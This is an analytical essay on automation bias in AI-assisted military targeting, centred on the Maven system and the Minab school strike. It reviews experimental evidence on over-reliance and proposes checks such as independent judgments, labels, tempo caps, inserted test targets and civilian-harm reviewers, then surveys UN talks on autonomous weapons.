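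Research reviewed by Wilkins suggests that accountability between people works best when they know about it before they decide and do not know what their audience wants to hear. A targeting staff usually knows exactly what its commander wants, so an officer from outside the campaign would be a better audience. If she questioned staff about one in 50 recommendations, a cell that handles 320 a day would have about six conversations, which would take an hour and a half at 15 minutes each. She would have to ask about refusals as well as approvals, because staff who answer only for wrongful strikes can protect themselves by rejecting good targets.

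In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon designate one accountable individual for every engagement in which AI generates or recommends the target. That would make it easier to establish who is accountable for a mistake, but it could also make everyone else less careful. Cymek's results on individual feedback suggest that it would be safer to name a person for each check as well as for the whole engagement.

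### Judging before the machine answers

Another measure is to have the analyst write down what she thinks a building is before the software shows her its label. This keeps the label from directing her attention, and it leaves a record of any disagreement even if she later accepts the label. In the worked example above, her objections identified most of the machine's errors only because she had judged each building independently of the software.

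In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had about 200 people choose ingredient swaps to make a meal healthier, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some received the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. The main comparison pooled all three obstacles, so it does not show how much answering first helps on its own. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an armed force that chose software by user ratings might well reject them.

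Answering before seeing the machine's advice only partly protects against its errors. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the West Point cadets all answered first, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice.

If forming an unaided view adds ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets need about 167 extra hours. One person in the chain could do it for each target while the other four work as usual. The measure fails if she learns the answer some other way, such as from a file named "rocket storage". Even an unnamed file suggests that the building is military, because somebody nominated it. Mixing in ordinary buildings that nobody had nominated would remove that clue but add work.

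A separate judgment is more likely to catch an error if it also draws on separate data. One checker could receive only the coordinates, a new satellite image and public maps. This would fit most obviously into vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target. But The Decoder describes vetting as optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

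### Labels that survive the summary

The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo. They could have learned this from a label on the report, provided nobody removed it when rewriting or shortening the text.

Software could carry such information forward automatically and block any summary that lacks it. The commander's slide for the warehouse would then show that the latest independent evidence was six years old, that it came from one report and that no person had examined the site since. This takes a few seconds to read and gives the commander a reason to ask whether the rockets are there, though it does not answer that question.

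There is little evidence that labels change decisions. At Minab, commanders reportedly approved some strikes despite warnings about old records. In the NASA report described earlier, half of Skitka's participants saw the word "Verify" added to every instruction from an automated aid, and they made as many errors as the other half. A prompt that appears every time gives people no reason to check one item more than another.

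Labels may help more if they appear selectively and block an action. For example, the software could hold back any record more than two years old until someone attached a new picture or a named officer signed a waiver. The rule could still fail if correcting a record's spelling gave it a new date, or if an officer signed 400 waivers in an afternoon. An "AI-generated" label will become uninformative if nearly every document carries it, and some readers may use it as an excuse to dismiss good work.

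Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose keeping a readable record of the reasoning an AI system produces before it makes a recommendation. A reviewer could learn from it, for example, that the system had relied on a six-year-old report. But a fluent explanation can persuade people without describing how the system reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want buyers to consider requiring that these records be faithful, which is harder than only requiring records.

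### Practice with failures

Skitka's NASA report also compares three kinds of instruction given to 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. As before, the aid gave six wrong instructions.

| What the students learned beforehand | Average number of wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, because people over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

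Only the full explanation significantly reduced errors, and only commission errors, in which students followed a wrong instruction. This short briefing cut them by about a third, but students still followed more than two of every six wrong instructions. Knowing about automation bias may prompt someone to check an instruction she has been given, but she still won't know when to look if the machine gives no alert.

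Experiencing a decision aid's failures may teach people more than hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a decision aid for a simulated process-control plant and let some of them see it fail during training. Those people later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but may not fully prevent it.

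CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for people who use AI systems, but also finds that a poor interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users. A clearer altitude display aboard the Vincennes, for example, might have helped as much as more training.

Training wears off, and real errors may be too rare to keep people alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

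Airport security has the same problem, since hardly any passengers carry a bomb. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag, and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets supervisors score their performance. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection when targets became rare again. Much of the gain came from participants being more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms.

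A targeting staff could do something similar. Suppose ten of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and an exercise team adds 40 more that it knows to be wrong. The share of wrong nominations rises from 1 per cent to almost 5. At six minutes each, the additions take four hours of reviewers' time. If the staff catch 12 of the 40, their supervisor learns that they catch about 30 per cent of such errors, with a plausible range of roughly 18 to 45 per cent. The public has no comparable figure for most targeting staffs.

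The test items have to resemble the errors that matter. If every item contains a mistyped coordinate, the staff will get better at finding only that kind of error. At least some items should look consistent within the folder, so that the staff can find the error only by checking another source. Putting false targets into a live system is also dangerous, as the NORAD alarm of November 1979 showed. The software would have to prevent anyone from sending a test item to a weapon, and the exercise team would have to account for every item before the list left the building.

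### Time, staff and the right to stop

These measures don't help a reviewer who has no time to carry them out. The simplest way to limit tempo is to cap the number of recommendations a cell may approve in an hour, based on how many its reviewers can examine properly. For the cell of three reviewers described earlier, the cap would be 30. Any further recommendations would wait, and the commander would have to decide openly whether to add staff or drop targets.

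The time-pressure experiments described earlier took place outside real workplaces, but there is some evidence from airport screeners at work. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed records of inserted threats at an international airport and found that screeners did worse late in a session when bags were arriving quickly.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war as ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026), also citing CSIS, reports that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If checking each target took an analyst with independent data an hour, that pace would require 25 to 42 analysts on 12-hour shifts. The first day would have required 84, or fewer if they had started before the strikes. These are small numbers for a campaign of that size, though the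 hour per target is a guess.

A cap can fail if headquarters shortens the official review time until the cap no longer limits anything, or labels every target urgent.

Dedicated civilian-harm reviewers counter diffusion of responsibility because looking for civilians is their whole job, so nobody else's check duplicates it. The Biden administration built up this capability after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times. No public count exists of the strikes these reviewers stopped or changed, so the best case for them rests on the kind of work they do. They also need a guaranteed place in the process. Before Minab, staffing cuts had almost eliminated Central Command's team, and planners did not include the remaining staff.

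A right to stop an action is meant for people who have doubts but little authority. It would let an analyst return a target for another look without proving it was wrong. The officer aboard the AWACS had such a right before the Black Hawk shootdown, but did not realise how soon the pilots would fire. The right would therefore need a definite moment at which people may use it. People who use it and turn out to be mistaken would also need protection. No experiment described here tests such a right in a military chain. It could fail through overuse, if anxious staff stop too many actions, or through disuse, if staff have seen someone punished for speaking up.

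Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The United States has no such rule. One could have helped after the strike on the school on 28 February. The Los Angeles Times reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, so commanders could have suspended other strikes that relied on equally old records. But a rule that halts a whole campaign would give an enemy a reason to fake civilian deaths and commanders a reason not to look for real ones. Pausing only strikes with the same flaw as the harmful one would reduce both problems.

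### Using AI to check AI

Software can make some of these checks much faster. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The Los Angeles Times attributes this description to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also said that the work had already caught some anomalies.

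That is the only public evidence that the new functions work, and it is weak. Nobody has reported how many anomalies the software caught, whether any would have led to a wrongful strike, how many sound targets it flagged or how many bad ones it passed. The source may also have a stake in whether the functions are seen to work. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) had described the company's new focus on civilian protection.

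Having software check every target against other sources is a reasonable idea. Semafor argues that AI can take in far more information than people can, and that an internet search could have prevented the strike, since Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Military experts told Semafor that reviewers could already ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but would normally do so only after noticing an anomaly themselves. If the comparison ran on every target, reviewers would not have to notice an anomaly first. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

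The usefulness of a second check depends on its sources. Re-examining only the folder can reveal that two reports disagree, but it will not catch an outdated entry that nothing in the folder contradicts. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main targeting database. Software without access to them could not have found the 2019 note about changes at the school. Public maps are more independent but can be wrong, and an enemy can edit them to make a barracks look like a clinic.

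Staff may also defer to the new checking software. Some people at Central Command already expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and the new functions give them a better reason to treat the absence of a flag as clearance. Whether this does harm depends on how good the human checks already were. Suppose the new software catches 60 per cent of wrong targets, and people and software miss errors independently.

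| Wrong targets that pass, out of 100 | People alone caught 30% | People alone caught 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 70 | 30 |
| Software added, people check as before | 28 | 12 |
| Software added, people catch half as many | 34 | 26 |
| Software added, people stop checking | 40 | 40 |

If a staff stops checking altogether once it has the software, it still gains if it was catching few errors before, but ends up worse off if it was catching most of them. A headquarters cannot know which case applies to it without inserting test items. To limit deference, the software could withhold its verdict until a person has recorded their own, and could list the sources it was unable to consult.

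Experience with earlier versions of the technology gives no reason to assume that adding AI protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of strikes in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven's early AI had reduced harm, and according to its title, harm increased. The increase may have had other causes, and a tool that helps find targets differs from one designed to reject them, but claims about the new functions still need their own evidence.

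### The military objection

Checks can also lead to deaths. While an analyst waits for a new picture, a missile launcher may drive away or fire and kill people, and those deaths matter as much as deaths in a wrongly targeted building. A soldier under drone attack might make a modest argument for speed. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, went further and claimed that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

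The objection is strongest for targets that are both dangerous and recently observed. A check is worth the delay if it is expected to save more lives than would be lost while waiting. Suppose a building's record has a one-in-20 chance of being wrong, a wrongful strike would kill 20 civilians, and the check finds half of such errors. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 lives per target. A launcher that a drone filmed ten minutes ago might have only a one-in-100 chance of being something else, so the same check would save an average of 0.1 lives. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the launcher fires during the delay and kills six soldiers, as the drone did at Port Shuaiba, waiting leads to an average of 0.6 deaths. On these invented figures, the crew should strike the launcher at once, while the building can wait unless the delay would lead to more than 0.5 deaths on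 average.

Commanders may argue that striking many fixed sites suddenly also protects their own forces, because it stops the enemy from organising a response. That is a real reason not to delay strikes on the first day of a war, but it matters much less for checks made beforehand. Semafor reports that the Minab compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so there was time to check it when no soldier's life depended on a quick decision.

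Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western forces cannot target at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight. He concludes that they should redesign that oversight, decide now which judgments stay with people, and use the same technology to improve the checks. He notes that a British legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Checking the facts faster would leave more time to discuss whether a strike is wise, if commanders did not use that time for more targets.

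### What states have agreed

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) includes a clause on automation bias, quoted by Kahn and colleagues. The clause calls on states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its abilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgments and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the American-led declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including programs that rank targets.

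The clause commits governments to training, which has some of the clearest experimental support of any measure but also clear limits. A state could comply by giving staff an hour's lecture, without checking whether they then catch more errors or giving them time to look for any. Heng also proposes institutions that question assumptions and keep audit trails when governments decide whether to use force, but these proposals too are untested.

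The UN talks on autonomous weapons have used broader wording. A provisional text of May 2025, also quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Those measures could include screen design, staffing and tempo as well as training, though "as much as possible" lets each state decide how much to do.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but did not settle whether it would be binding. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons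 regulation* (2026), it gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block new measures. News reports of the conference do not mention whether the wording on automation bias survived. Even if that wording becomes binding, it may apply only to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so a treaty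 limited to autonomous weapons would not cover how Central Command chose targets in Iran.
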